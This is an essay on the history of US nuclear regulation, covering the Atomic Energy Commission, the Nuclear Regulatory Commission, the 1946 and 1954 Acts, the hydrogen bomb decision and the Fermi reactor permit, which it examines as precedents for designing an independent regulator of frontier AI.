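# The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as precedents for an independent AI regulator

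## What does it mean to insulate a regulator, and from whom?

The United States has governed nuclear power through two civilian agencies, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The AEC ran the country's atomic programme from 1947 to January 1975. It produced material for weapons, developed reactors, encouraged private companies to build them and, from the 1950s, licensed those companies' plants. The Union of Concerned Scientists recounts in *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2013) that critics saw a conflict of interest in promoting and regulating the same technology. In 1974 Congress split the agency and gave safety regulation to the NRC, which is still responsible for it.

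The Atomic Energy Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were both set up as independent commissions. The president appoints several members of such a commission for fixed, staggered terms, and they run the agency together with some freedom from White House control. Some people who want the government to license frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) propose an agency with this design. Whether the design is worth copying depends on whom it protected the regulator from and whether that protection held.

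The NRC's central power is licensing. On the traditional route, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Regulation in the United States* (2023), a company first obtains a construction permit, for which the NRC examines the site closely but needs only a general description of the reactor. During construction, the company applies for an operating licence, which it needs before loading fuel. The NRC could therefore demand expensive changes to a nearly finished plant, so since the late 1980s it has also offered a combined licence to build and run one. On either route, the applicant must give reasonable assurance of "adequate protection" of public health and safety. The main accident concern is a release of radioactive material. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if cooling fails. Designers therefore use several independent safeguards, the last of which in existing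 plants is the containment, a massive shell of reinforced concrete.

### Four sources of pressure

Insulating a regulator means protecting its decisions, by law or in practice, from a specific outside pressure. A regulator of a strategic technology faces pressure from at least four sources. A president may want plants approved before an election, or a costly rule dropped. The industry wants requirements that are predictable and cheap to meet, and it holds much of the technical data and many of the jobs that the regulator's staff might take next. The military may want material, secrecy or exemptions. Officials at the agency that promotes the technology succeed when reactors get built, so they see a safety objection as a delay. Three former NRC chairs write in *Why the US must protect the independence of its nuclear regulator* (Burns, Macfarlane and Meserve, 2025) that the NRC was created to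 separate regulation from that promotional role.

Congress needed separate rules to insulate the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, a small agency that oversees safety at the government's nuclear weapons sites, from each of these pressures. As Selin (2013) notes in *What Makes an Agency Independent?*, no more than three of its members may belong to one party, which limits what a president can do with appointments. Members must be civilians, and they may have no significant financial relationship with the Energy Department, which runs the sites, or with any of its contractors. Without the rule about contractors, the party limit would still constrain the president but would not protect the board from contractors.

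A clause that seems to protect an agency from a particular pressure can also fail to do so. Certain officials at NASA, the space agency, must come from civilian life, yet by Selin's account the secretary of defense may review NASA's actions for harm to the Defense Department's interests. The military can therefore influence NASA's decisions without holding a top post there.

### The devices

Some devices govern who decides. When an agency is headed by several members, a president who wants a new policy must win over a majority of them rather than a single administrator. Staggered terms expire in different years, so a new president cannot replace everyone at once. A party-balance rule caps the number of members from any one party, so some members come from outside the president's party. For-cause removal means that the president may dismiss a member only for stated faults such as neglect of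 duty. The Supreme Court allowed this protection in 1935 but overruled that decision in 2026. Without it, a fixed term does little more than set an end date, because the president can dismiss a member before then.

Appointments weaken these protections sooner than the length of the terms suggests. *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management* (Lewis 2004) cites an estimate by Susan Snyder and Barry Weingast that a president typically needed only about two years of filling vacancies to control the National Labor Relations Board.

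Other devices affect what happens to a decision after the agency makes it. Most agencies must send their important draft rules to the president's budget office, the Office of Management and Budget, before issuing them. An agency exempt from this review can issue a rule that the White House dislikes. Separate funding lets an agency collect and spend its own money, which weakens threats from the budget office and from the congressional committees that vote funds. Mandatory expert advice is a milder device. Congress requires the agency to consult outside specialists, as the NRC must consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), and an agency that ignores their advice has to explain why. Selin points out that Congress can also use such committees to gain influence over an agency, so they may expose it to one source of pressure while protecting it from another.

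Fees from applicants and licensees cover more than 90 per cent of the NRC's budget, according to the National Academies. Congress still votes on that budget each year, so the fees give the agency little freedom from politicians. They also give the companies that pay them a standing reason to complain about how large they are.

Most of these devices insulate the regulator from the president. A commissioner with a secure term, on a balanced commission that is free of White House review, can still hope for a job with a reactor manufacturer. Conflict-of-interest rules address that problem, but they come up far less often in arguments about independence.

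### Why a legislature would want this

In the late 1930s Senator Harry Truman wanted an independent commission, not a cabinet department, to regulate the nation's waterways. "Transportation should be no political football," he told the Senate. Once he was president, such commissions were insulated from him, and Lewis writes that he deplored the fragmented transport policy that such choices had produced and came to favour a single department.

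The political scientist Terry Moe built a general theory on this kind of motive in a 1989 chapter, *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure*. According to Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of graduate students' notes on the chapter, the groups that win a fight over a new agency know they will lose power one day. They therefore write a detailed mandate, fill the agency with professionals who will guard their own autonomy, keep political appointees few and favour court-like procedures. The losers also take part in the bargain, and ask for rights to present evidence, to appeal and to delay, because a slow agency does them less harm. Presidents later add their own layer of structure. Moe concludes that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective".

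In reactor licensing, an applicant or an interested outsider can challenge the NRC staff's proposed decision before a panel of administrative judges, then before the commissioners and potentially in a federal appeals court. This process would suit both camps, because politicians cannot easily intervene in it, as the winners want, and opponents can use it to contest decisions. On Moe's theory, an agency may be slow partly because of the procedures that keep it independent.

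Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast, whose argument Lewis sets beside Moe's, explained why the House, the Senate and the president may fail to agree on a new policy even when all three might gain from it. Each suspects that another, above all the president, will distort it later. A promise not to interfere is worthless while the means of interfering remain. Restrictive procedures and precise statutes remove some of those means, which makes the promise believable, or what political scientists call a credible commitment.

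Different groups need different assurances about a regulator's independence. An applicant for a reactor licence can spend hundreds of millions of dollars on tests, analyses and documents, and will hesitate if the next administration may rewrite the standard. People who live near the plant want to know that neither the next administration nor the plant's owner can relax the standard. A rival government weighing an American promise about weapons material would ask whether the military could overrule the civilians who made it. Protecting the regulator from the president gives the applicant considerable reassurance, but gives the rival government much less.

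Both theories expect the commitment to survive an election, but Lewis points out that a new majority can repeal the statute that contains it. Repeal is hard in the American system, which partly protects the commitment. Lewis adds that Congress often doesn't want to repeal the statute, because an agency shielded from the president tends to stay closer to the preferences of the middle of Congress, which change slowly. If Lewis is right, the commitment depends on Congress's continued support.

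### Do insulated agencies last, and are they independent?

Lewis tested the idea on 423 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, of which 250 had ended by 1997. Agencies outside the budget office's normal budget review had an estimated chance of close to 60 per cent of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others. The estimate was about 35 per cent for agencies with fixed terms and 25 per cent for those without, and party-balance rules were associated with more than double the chance of survival. Other things equal, agencies under a single head were about three times as likely as commissions to survive fifty years. Commissions did well only when they also had fixed terms and party balance.

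Very few of these agencies were old enough to be observed for fifty years, so the long-run figures come from a fitted model rather than a count. Lewis also assumed, without showing it, that insulated agencies make policy closer to Congress's wishes. The study measured how long an organisation survived, which can differ from how long its work or independence lasted. The AEC's work carried on elsewhere after the agency ended at twenty-eight years, and an agency can also survive but lose its freedom to decide. The NRC is not on Lewis's list of agencies exempt from ordinary budget review, an exemption that had one of the strongest links to survival.

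Selin measured independence more directly, by coding 50 features of the statutes and procedures that governed 321 agencies and bureaus in 2013. Selin then used a statistical model to combine the features into two scores, one for limits on choosing and removing an agency's leaders and one for limits on political review of its decisions. Each score has an average of zero and a standard deviation of one.

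| Agency | Protection of leaders | Protection of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve Board | 1.866 | 3.819 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 1.420 | 1.972 |
| Department of Energy | −0.340 | 1.533 |
| Environmental Protection Agency | −0.363 | 0.316 |

The NRC scores well above average on both measures, though far below the central bank on the second. Its 0.44-point lead over the Energy Department in the protection of decisions is weak evidence of a real difference, because each estimate has an uncertainty of nearly half a point. On paper, the clear difference between the NRC and a cabinet department was the protection of the NRC's leaders.

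Selin then matched 86 agencies to a survey from 2007 and 2008 in which nearly 2,400 federal executives rated the White House's influence over their agencies' policies. Executives reported less influence where agencies' decisions were shielded from political review, but limits on appointment and removal made no detectable difference. Selin is cautious about the second result, since a president who has appointed loyal people doesn't need to pressure them openly. Still, the finding counts against treating for-cause removal protection as the whole of independence.

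The exemption from White House review of rules was also vulnerable, because presidents had created that review by executive order and could extend it the same way. President Trump did so in February 2025, as Stein describes in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, and the NRC was among the agencies affected.

### Capture

None of Selin's scores measures industry influence. The danger of such influence is usually called capture, a term people use loosely. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) defines it as an industry, by its own intent and action, repeatedly turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. A claim of capture therefore requires an account of the public interest that evidence could prove wrong, a shift in policy away from that interest, and action by the industry that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

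A rule that saves companies money does not meet this standard, since good rules and honest mistakes sometimes do that too. A suggestive document does not meet it either. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the Commission was bound in time to take the "business and railroad view of things". Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss observe that it proves only that a man with a stake in the outcome predicted capture.

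They also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. In weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with none. In strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or with a wholly new agency. Evidence of weak capture is a reason to repair a regulator, but critics often present it as a reason to abolish one.

The public interest is still hard to define. Carpenter, writing for ProMarket, suggests taking the definition from the statutes that Congress has passed. This gives a usable standard for the NRC, "adequate protection", but it works badly for the AEC. Congress had told the AEC to promote reactors as well as regulate them, so an official who went easy on a manufacturer might have been obeying the law.

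Companies within the industry also want different things from a regulator. The National Academies report that operators of existing reactors value stable requirements and are wary of sweeping change, while some companies with new designs want large departures from the rules. We therefore can't tell from strictness alone whether a strict and slow regulator is serving the public or protecting established firms from newcomers.

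### Timeline

- 1946: Congress passes the Atomic Energy Act and gives atomic energy to a civilian commission.
- 1947: The AEC takes over the atomic programme.
- 1954: Congress opens nuclear power to private companies, with the AEC as both promoter and licensing authority.
- 1974: Congress votes to split the AEC.
- January 1975: The NRC begins work as a separate safety regulator.
- 1979: A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melts down.
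- February 2025: President Trump orders independent agencies to submit their rules to White House review.
- May 2025: President Trump signs a set of nuclear orders, one of which directs a reform of the NRC.
- 2026: The Supreme Court overrules the 1935 decision that had allowed for-cause removal.

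## What kind of control over atomic energy did Congress choose in 1946?

During the Second World War, the US Army developed the atomic bomb through the Manhattan Project, a secret programme under General Leslie Groves. After the war, Congress had to decide who should take over the project's laboratories, factories and stock of bomb material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian commission in charge, and people usually remember the debate as a contest that civilians won against soldiers. Civilian control did not necessarily make the commission independent, since the president and the members of Congress are civilians too.

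### A bill from the War Department

The first bill grew out of the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and scientists who advised the secretary of war on atomic policy. In the summer of 1945 they discussed a draft by two War Department lawyers. According to Atomic Archive's *Notes of the Interim Committee Meeting*, they wanted future commissioners to receive a daily allowance instead of a salary, to make the posts less open to political pressure. A salaried administrator and a deputy would run the agency.

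On 3 October 1945 President Truman urged Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, sponsored by Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson. Groves told a House hearing that the new commission needed the sweeping powers the bill gave it. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* reports that three leading physicists, Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, found the bill acceptable, with some misgivings, but that many scientists at the project's Chicago and Oak Ridge sites complained about it. Time reported that they disliked its emphasis on secrecy, which they thought reflected the Army's view of the atom as primarily a weapon.

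The posts of administrator and deputy were also contentious. The bill's sponsors meant civilians to hold these powerful posts, but the National WWII Museum's *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946* describes some of the provisions as apparent back doors to continued military influence. The drafters had chiefly considered how to insulate the commission from politicians. Part-time commissioners with other careers would owe the president little, but they would depend heavily on the two full-time officials, whom the military might hope to influence.

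### What the White House wanted

Truman withdrew his support for the bill as opposition grew in late 1945. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a special Senate committee on atomic energy, introduced a substitute. It stressed research and openness and required commissioners to work full time. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it gave the military. According to Atomic Archive, he also thought more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

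In a letter to McMahon dated 1 February 1946, Truman asked for a commission made up only of civilians, preferably three, all full-time government employees (Truman Library 1946). He also wanted the government to be the only owner and producer of bomb material. He did not mention how a president might remove a commissioner, so the letter leaves open whether he turned against the May-Johnson bill partly because its commission would have been too independent of him.

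*Presidential Management and Budgeting from War to Peace* (Lee, 2022) recounts that Harold Smith, President Truman's budget director, told the Senate committee that commissioners should serve at the pleasure of the president, who could then dismiss them for any reason. A senator suggested treating the agency like the independent regulatory commissions. Smith replied that those commissions needed autonomy because they acted partly as courts, but managing atomic energy was not judicial work. He also wanted a general manager appointed by the president. Without one, he warned, division heads would go to whichever commissioner was likely to give them the answer they wanted.

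Truman had approved Smith's position in January, so the White House clearly wanted civilian control to mean presidential control. That approval is weaker evidence of why Truman had dropped the May-Johnson bill some weeks earlier. Accounts disagree on whether Smith's office had examined that bill before Truman endorsed it. According to the museum's history, it had not, but Atomic Archive reports that the affected agencies had approved the bill. Critics objected most loudly to the military's role, and The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* gives that role as the reason Congress and eventually Truman rejected the bill.

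### What the commissioners got

Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* on 1 August 1946. The act followed the White House's advice on ownership and the general manager, but not on the commissioners' job security.

| Question | Advice from Truman and Smith | The Act as passed |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Three, full-time | Five, full-time |
| Dismissal | At the president's pleasure | For "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" |
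| General manager | The president appoints | The president appoints, with the Senate's consent |
| Heads of divisions | The general manager appoints | The commission appoints |
| Bomb material | The government owns and produces it | The commission owns it and nearly all the plants that make it |

The dismissal clause matched the Federal Trade Commission Act's for-cause rule, which the Supreme Court had upheld in 1935. After an initial two years, commissioners would serve five-year terms, with one term ending each year. Congress thus chose the model that Smith had told it not to use.

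The president kept other means of control. He chose the chairman and the general manager, and the commissioners could only recommend that he remove the manager. At least once a year he set the commission's output of fissionable material, the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain a chain reaction in a bomb. He could also direct the commission to deliver material or weapons to the armed forces. Commissioners could disagree with these decisions and keep their jobs, but they could not overrule him.

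Partisan politics also soon disrupted the staggered terms. In 1948 Truman renominated the sitting commissioners for terms of one to five years. Republican leaders, who controlled the Senate and hoped to win the presidency that autumn, would not let the Senate consider the nominations, and the rule that commissioners could be removed only for cause gave no protection against this. Congress instead extended the existing terms by two years, so that they would all expire together in 1950. Truman complained in a statement (Truman Library, 1948) that the change gave the programme "an aura of uncertainty and of partisan politics". He signed the bill because the commissioners' terms would otherwise have expired within a month.

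### The military's right of appeal

The Act barred commissioners from any other employment, and an 1870 law already kept serving officers out of civil posts, but the Act's clause on commissioners did not explicitly require them to be civilians. Congress made an exception to the 1870 law for one job, the director of the commission's Division of Military Application, which it reserved for a member of the armed forces.

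Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican on McMahon's committee, secured a larger role for the military. His amendment created the Military Liaison Committee, a group of officers chosen by the secretaries of war and the navy. His first version let these officers take up any matter they thought affected the common defence. After a public outcry, he limited them to the military applications of atomic energy, but they still decided which matters counted as military applications.

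The commission had to consult the Military Liaison Committee on matters such as making and storing bombs, supplying material for military research and controlling information about weapons. The committee could make written recommendations. If it thought something the commission did, planned or failed to do would harm the armed services' responsibilities, it could complain to the two secretaries. Either secretary could then take the complaint to the president, "whose decision shall be final".

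Civilians kept custody of the programme, but the military could appeal disputes with them to the President. This gave the military much more than a right to be heard, but less than a veto. On paper at least, the commission had to keep the officers fully informed about military applications, and the officers had to keep the commission fully informed about atomic work in the services.

In the Act's opening declaration, Congress promised public welfare, free competition and world peace, but made all of them subject to the "paramount objective" of common defence and security. The controls it chose were therefore not much of a concession by people who wanted atomic energy for peace.

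### Monopoly, secrecy and a committee of Congress

The 1946 Act relied mainly on government ownership, whereas today's nuclear regulator oversees companies that own their plants. The commission owned all fissionable material in the country, though laboratories could borrow some for research, and private owners would receive compensation for any they already had. The commission also owned all the plants that produced such material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could run the commission's plants under contract. Because uranium-fuelled power reactors also make plutonium, which is fissionable, government ownership of these plants ruled out a private nuclear power industry until Congress changed the law in 1954.

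Truman had written that the disadvantages of a government monopoly were small compared with the danger of letting anyone else own these materials. The monopoly also limited industry pressure on the commission for a time. The commission's contractors wanted things from it, but no reactor owner was asking for a licence or contesting a safety rule. Congress did tell the commission to distribute enough material for widespread research, set safety standards for the researchers who borrowed it, and take it back from anyone who ignored those standards. Congress thus gave the commission the job of both encouraging and policing a use of atomic materials from the start, though on a small scale.

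The bill's secrecy provisions changed more than its ownership provisions before it became law. McMahon's bill reflected the Manhattan Project scientists' wish for open research, but late amendments added heavy penalties for passing on secrets. The Act created a category called restricted data, which covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using that material to generate power, unless the commission decided that publication was safe. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but a physicist's new calculation about reactors could be restricted data as soon as it was written.

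Secrecy on this scale meant that few outsiders could judge the commission's work, so Congress created its own body to do so. The version of the bill that McMahon (1946) reported to the Senate in April already included the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The committee had nine senators and nine representatives, and no more than five from each chamber could belong to the same party. All bills on atomic energy went to the committee, and it could send legislation to the floor of both houses, a power that joint committees almost never have. The Act also required the commission to keep the Joint Committee "fully and currently" informed.

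The AEC answered to a single congressional committee that knew its secrets and wrote its laws, whereas an ordinary agency answers to separate House and Senate committees and can sometimes play one against the other. Few other members of Congress had the information to contradict the committee. The Act protected the commissioners from dismissal by the president but exposed them to unusually close oversight by Congress, and both features matter when the AEC is used as a model of independence.

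### A decision the commission did not make

In September 1949 the United States learned that the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb. Lewis Strauss, one of the five commissioners, wrote to his colleagues on 5 October that the time had come for a "quantum jump". He meant the hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super. Existing bombs split heavy atoms, whereas the Super would fuse light ones. In theory, its builders could make it as powerful as they liked by adding more fuel, though nobody yet knew whether it would work.

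The commission turned to its General Advisory Committee, nine civilian experts whom the president appointed under the Act, with Oppenheimer as chairman. Eight of the nine met at the end of October. *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the commission, describes a report that began with production and engineering. The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they recommended against an all-out programme, because it would need scarce materials and much more theoretical work, and because nobody could confine such a weapon to military targets.

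The members differed on what the country should do instead. Six wanted to renounce the weapon unconditionally and called it "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge against it. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written beforehand that he would need to hear good arguments to recommend against going ahead.

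The commissioners reported to Truman on 9 November, split three to two. David Lilienthal, the chairman, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against developing the Super at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach the Soviet Union secretly about international control and, if that failed, to let the president go ahead with the Defense Department's approval. The majority was not firm, since Pike had been undecided six days earlier and Smyth wanted to be free to reconsider within a year. By the end of the month, Strauss had hardened his position and urged Truman to pursue the bomb "at the highest priority".

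The commissioners treated their majority vote as advice, though in an agency with real power over strategy it would have been the decision. They later told the Joint Committee that they had been unanimous on one point, that the choice belonged to the president.

Before deciding whether to accept the majority's advice, Truman asked a special committee of the National Security Council on 18 November to study the question. The committee consisted of Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson, so the chairman of the AEC now had one voice among three. The military's views reached Truman through this committee and through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, so no secretary had to use the formal right of appeal that Vandenberg had won.

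The duty to share information worked badly. Smyth and John Manley, the advisory committee's secretary, noted that the military had complete access to the commission's technical data but gave almost nothing back about military needs. Paul Fine, an analyst on the commission's staff, tried to fill the gap. He estimated that unless the new bombs were very large, they would devastate hardly more ground than the ordinary atomic bombs that the same materials and plants could produce. The Joint Chiefs answered more generally that Soviet possession of the weapon without American possession "would be intolerable".

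In January 1950 the Joint Chiefs wrote a critique of the advisory committee's position, and Lilienthal wanted to show it to Oppenheimer and the other advisers. An official reported that Truman regarded the paper as confidential advice to himself, and that Lilienthal could probably show it only to his fellow commissioners. The advisory committee, which Congress had created to give expert advice on atomic energy, therefore could not reply to the main argument against its position, even though General Omar Bradley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already briefed the Joint Committee on the paper.

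McMahon, who had sponsored the bill for civilian control, now led the Joint Committee and had become the hydrogen bomb's most energetic supporter in Congress. He sent Truman a 5,000-word letter opposing the civilian advisers' report and warning that catastrophe was "all but certain" if the Russians got the weapon first. On 27 January, members of the Joint Committee questioned the commissioners until Pike disclosed that three of them had opposed all-out development in November. Neither Pike nor Smyth would say whether he still opposed it. The statute gave the Joint Committee the right to be informed, and its members used that right to weaken a recommendation they disliked.

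Four days later the special committee met to settle its advice. Louis Johnson had the others remove a clause that would have postponed any decision on producing the bomb until scientists knew whether it would work. Lilienthal argued that the government had never examined its reliance on weapons of mass destruction, and that it needed to do so "if there was to be any substance to the principle of civilian control". Acheson mostly agreed but thought that pressure from Congress made delay impossible. The three men went to the White House at about 12.35 and left before 12.45. Truman told them that a quiet review might have been possible if Senator Edwin Johnson, the sponsor of the 1945 bill, had not mentioned the weapon on television. He then ordered the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

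Protection from dismissal hardly mattered to this outcome. Truman did not need to remove the three commissioners who had advised against the Super, because the law already gave him the strategic choice. Their independence may still have delayed the decision. Lilienthal reminded Acheson that if the commission had backed the weapon in November, nobody would have examined the underlying questions. But Hewlett and Duncan judge that the commissioners and advisers who argued on moral grounds gave up the immunity from political attack they had enjoyed as technical experts. McMahon thought that Oppenheimer's committee had gone beyond its competence.

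The decision whether to build a hydrogen bomb could hardly have been made on technical grounds alone. Whether the bomb would work was a technical matter, but its military value depended on targets and war plans that the armed services kept to themselves, and the case for renouncing it was a judgement about foreign policy. The public had no part in any of this. An essay in The New York Review of Books traces the absence of debate to wartime habits and the belief that national survival depended on atomic secrets, and notes that nobody audibly complained at the time about how the decision was made.

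The commission's unusual position in government also kept it out of later discussions. Truman's order came with a wider review of American strategy, and Acheson's draft left out the AEC chairman. According to Hewlett and Duncan, Acheson explained that a five-member commission was awkward to work with, that its chairman might not belong among department heads, and that it might have to tell the Joint Committee whatever it learned. Lilienthal accepted the first two reasons and did not dispute the third. The AEC's multiple members, separate standing and duty to Congress made it independent of the president, but also gave his advisers grounds for excluding it.

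The commission still had to build the weapon. Truman had left the commission and the Defense Department to decide together on the scale and pace of the work. On 2 February Robert LeBaron, chairman of the Military Liaison Committee, told the commissioners that his department must have a decisive role in interpreting the order, and that they should make more hydrogen fuel than the tests required. Pike asked whether the military had formally established a need for the bomb. LeBaron said it had not yet, because it was waiting for the commission's estimate of the cost.

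## What happened when one agency both promoted and regulated reactors?

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on reactors. Companies could now own them and see much of the technical data they needed, although the government still owned the fuel and lent it to them. Congress told the AEC to "encourage widespread participation" in peaceful atomic energy, and also to protect the public from radiation and license the companies' plants. The AEC continued to make weapons, and Walker, a historian at the NRC, writes in *Containing the Atom* (1992) that weapons and promotion took up most of its attention and resources.

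According to Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, officials promoted nuclear power mainly because they feared losing prestige to Britain and the Soviet Union, as the country did not urgently need the electricity. One commissioner, Thomas Murray, spoke of a "nuclear power race". In January 1955 the AEC offered to do research for companies in its own laboratories, subsidise some of their own research and waive fuel charges for seven years if they paid to build and run the plants.

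Democrats on the Joint Committee thought reactor development was too slow. In 1956 two of them, Representative Chet Holifield and Senator Albert Gore, proposed a bill ordering the AEC to build six reactors itself. The House narrowly rejected it, but the threat of a similar bill remained, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss badly wanted private projects to show progress. Many utility executives were hesitant because they expected no quick profits. Much of the pressure to promote reactors therefore came from Congress.

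To get a construction permit, an applicant had to give "reasonable assurance" that the plant would not pose undue risk to the public, but it could leave some safety questions open until it applied for an operating licence. The application was reviewed by the AEC's staff and by the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a part-time panel the AEC had formed in 1953. The commissioners then decided whether to grant the permit. One of them, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that the new industry would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

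At first the regulatory staff worked under the general manager, who also ran the promotional programmes. In 1961 the AEC moved them under a director of regulation, Harold Price, who reported directly to the commissioners. Critics thought this did not go far enough, because the same five commissioners still headed both sides of the agency. The regulators also depended on the development side for most of their safety research. A few years earlier, the Joint Committee's staff had advised against creating two agencies, mainly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people.

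### The Fermi reactor

In January 1956 the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities headed by Detroit Edison, applied to build a reactor on Lake Erie, about thirty miles from both Detroit and Toledo. The reactor, which the company named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, was a fast breeder, a design that produces at least as much fuel as it uses by making plutonium from uranium that cannot itself sustain a chain reaction. Its coolant was liquid sodium, which can burn or explode on contact with air or water.

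The only American experience with breeders was discouraging. In November 1955 scientists had partly melted the core of the AEC's small experimental breeder in Idaho during a test. Nobody had yet established why, under some conditions, that reactor's chain reaction sped up as the core grew hotter, when a safe reactor's should slow down.

*Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history that the NRC sponsored but did not control, uses the AEC's files to reconstruct what followed. On 6 June 1956 the ACRS wrote that there was "insufficient information available at this time" to give assurance that the reactor could run at the site without public hazard. It also doubted that experiments would settle the matter before the company wanted to start the plant. Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the detailed review, was about 95 per cent confident that the experiments would provide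 the assurance needed, but he put some colleagues' confidence as low as 50 per cent. His main worry was that nobody had built a prototype. He wrote that new technologies always produced surprises, and that many could be "matters of apparently trivial detail".

Price's staff were more hopeful. The company had agreed to carry out many of the tests the committee wanted, so they recommended a permit, and in early August the commissioners approved it three to one. "We are doing something that we ordinarily would not do," Commissioner Harold Vance told his colleagues. He explained that the AEC would normally wait until an applicant had met reasonable safety requirements, but waiting might delay "a very important program". He thought the chances of solving the problems were very good.

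Vance's explanation is strong evidence that the AEC's promotion of reactors changed a safety decision. He described the normal standard, said the AEC was departing from it, and gave the progress of the reactor programme as the reason. The AEC could answer that the permit allowed only construction, and that the company would have to resolve every doubt before it could operate the plant. Rogers McCullough, the chairman of the ACRS, accepted much of this. He told the committee's members that the AEC now clearly meant to tie its own breeder research to the project, so he did not think the AEC had gone against their advice.

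The AEC handled the committee's letter much less defensibly. In late June, Strauss told a House subcommittee that he would attend the ground-breaking on 8 August, although his agency had not yet decided on the permit. The next day Murray, who would cast the only vote against the permit, read the committee's conclusions aloud. When the Joint Committee asked for the full letter, the AEC wanted it kept confidential, arguing that advisers needed privacy to be candid. It refused to give Michigan's governor a copy, yet Price had given one to the company in mid-June. In October the AEC released the letter and admitted that requesting confidentiality had been a mistake.

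At the end of August, three trade unions with many members near the site had petitioned for a hearing, and the AEC decided to release the letter while handling their petitions. The unions had political motives as well as safety concerns, since they supported the Democrats and wanted more publicly owned power. The hearing opened in January 1957 and was the first in which experts publicly examined a reactor's safety. ACRS members testified that they stood by their letter. Price had warned the AEC's consultants that they might break conflict-of-interest laws by testifying voluntarily, and no atomic expert volunteered to testify for the unions. During the hearing, the AEC announced a contract giving the company up to $4.45 million in research and other help. The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, called the agency's double role "an invitation to schizophrenia". In December 1958 the AEC upheld the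 permit but required regular reports on safety research and the company's finances.

The unions took the AEC to court, fearing that it would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent millions. A federal appeals court set the permit aside, as the law review note *Atomic Energy Law* records, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority of the justices held that the AEC could wait until the operating stage to make its definitive safety finding, and that the company was building at its own risk. They would not assume that the money already spent would later sway the commissioners.

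The reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966 a piece of zirconium came loose inside the vessel and blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. The reactor shut down without a dangerous release of radiation. The accident came much closer to Brooks's warning about trivial details, because the loose metal belonged to a safety feature that the designers had added late. It did not bear out the committee's particular fear of a chain reaction that sped up with heat.

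### WASH-740 and the limit on liability

Companies also worried about who would pay for an accident. Private insurers offered up to $60 million in coverage per reactor, more than any other American industry could get, but a bad accident might cost far more. In 1957 a General Electric executive told the Joint Committee that the firm would stop work on the Dresden plant, near Chicago, unless Congress acted.

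The AEC struggled to estimate how much cover the industry would need:

| Estimate | Reactor assumed | Property damage in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner Libby, spring 1956 | 100 megawatts of heat | $50–200 million |
| AEC's correction, June 1956 | About 800 megawatts of heat | $180–900 million |
| WASH-740, 1957 | 500 megawatts of heat | $7 billion |
| Unpublished update, 1965 | Larger plants | $17 billion |

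At first the AEC wanted the government to provide unlimited cover. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee, did not want to give the industry a "blank check" and set a limit of $500 million. Walker and Wellock consider that figure rather arbitrary. Libby's low figures had helped Anderson, since they suggested that $500 million would cover almost anything.

In March 1957 the AEC published a study by its Brookhaven laboratory, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually called WASH-740. The study assumed a reactor thirty miles upwind of a major city, according to Nuclear Monitor (2007), an anti-nuclear newsletter. WASH-740 estimated that, in the worst case, an accident might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion of damage. The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely.

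Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act that August and kept Anderson's limit. Private and government coverage together came to $560 million, less than a twelfth of the worst-case damage estimate the AEC had just published. Congress could approve more money after an accident, but victims had no guarantee that it would.

Holifield had opposed the bill in 1956. He argued that if "hardheaded insurance companies" would not cover the full risk, the government should not encourage companies to take that risk near cities. He wanted the government to build the first reactors itself on isolated sites. Senator Henry Jackson, who sat on the same committee, pointed out that a small chance of an accident did not make the possible damage small. The AEC and the industry replied that their precautions made a disaster very unlikely, but that nobody could rule one out.

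Walker and Wellock consider the Act's motive largely promotional, although it also gave accident victims a source of compensation. It removed a financial obstacle that might have delayed private reactors. The AEC did not relax any engineering requirement in exchange, so the Act's effect on how soon companies would build reactors is clearer than its effect on safety.

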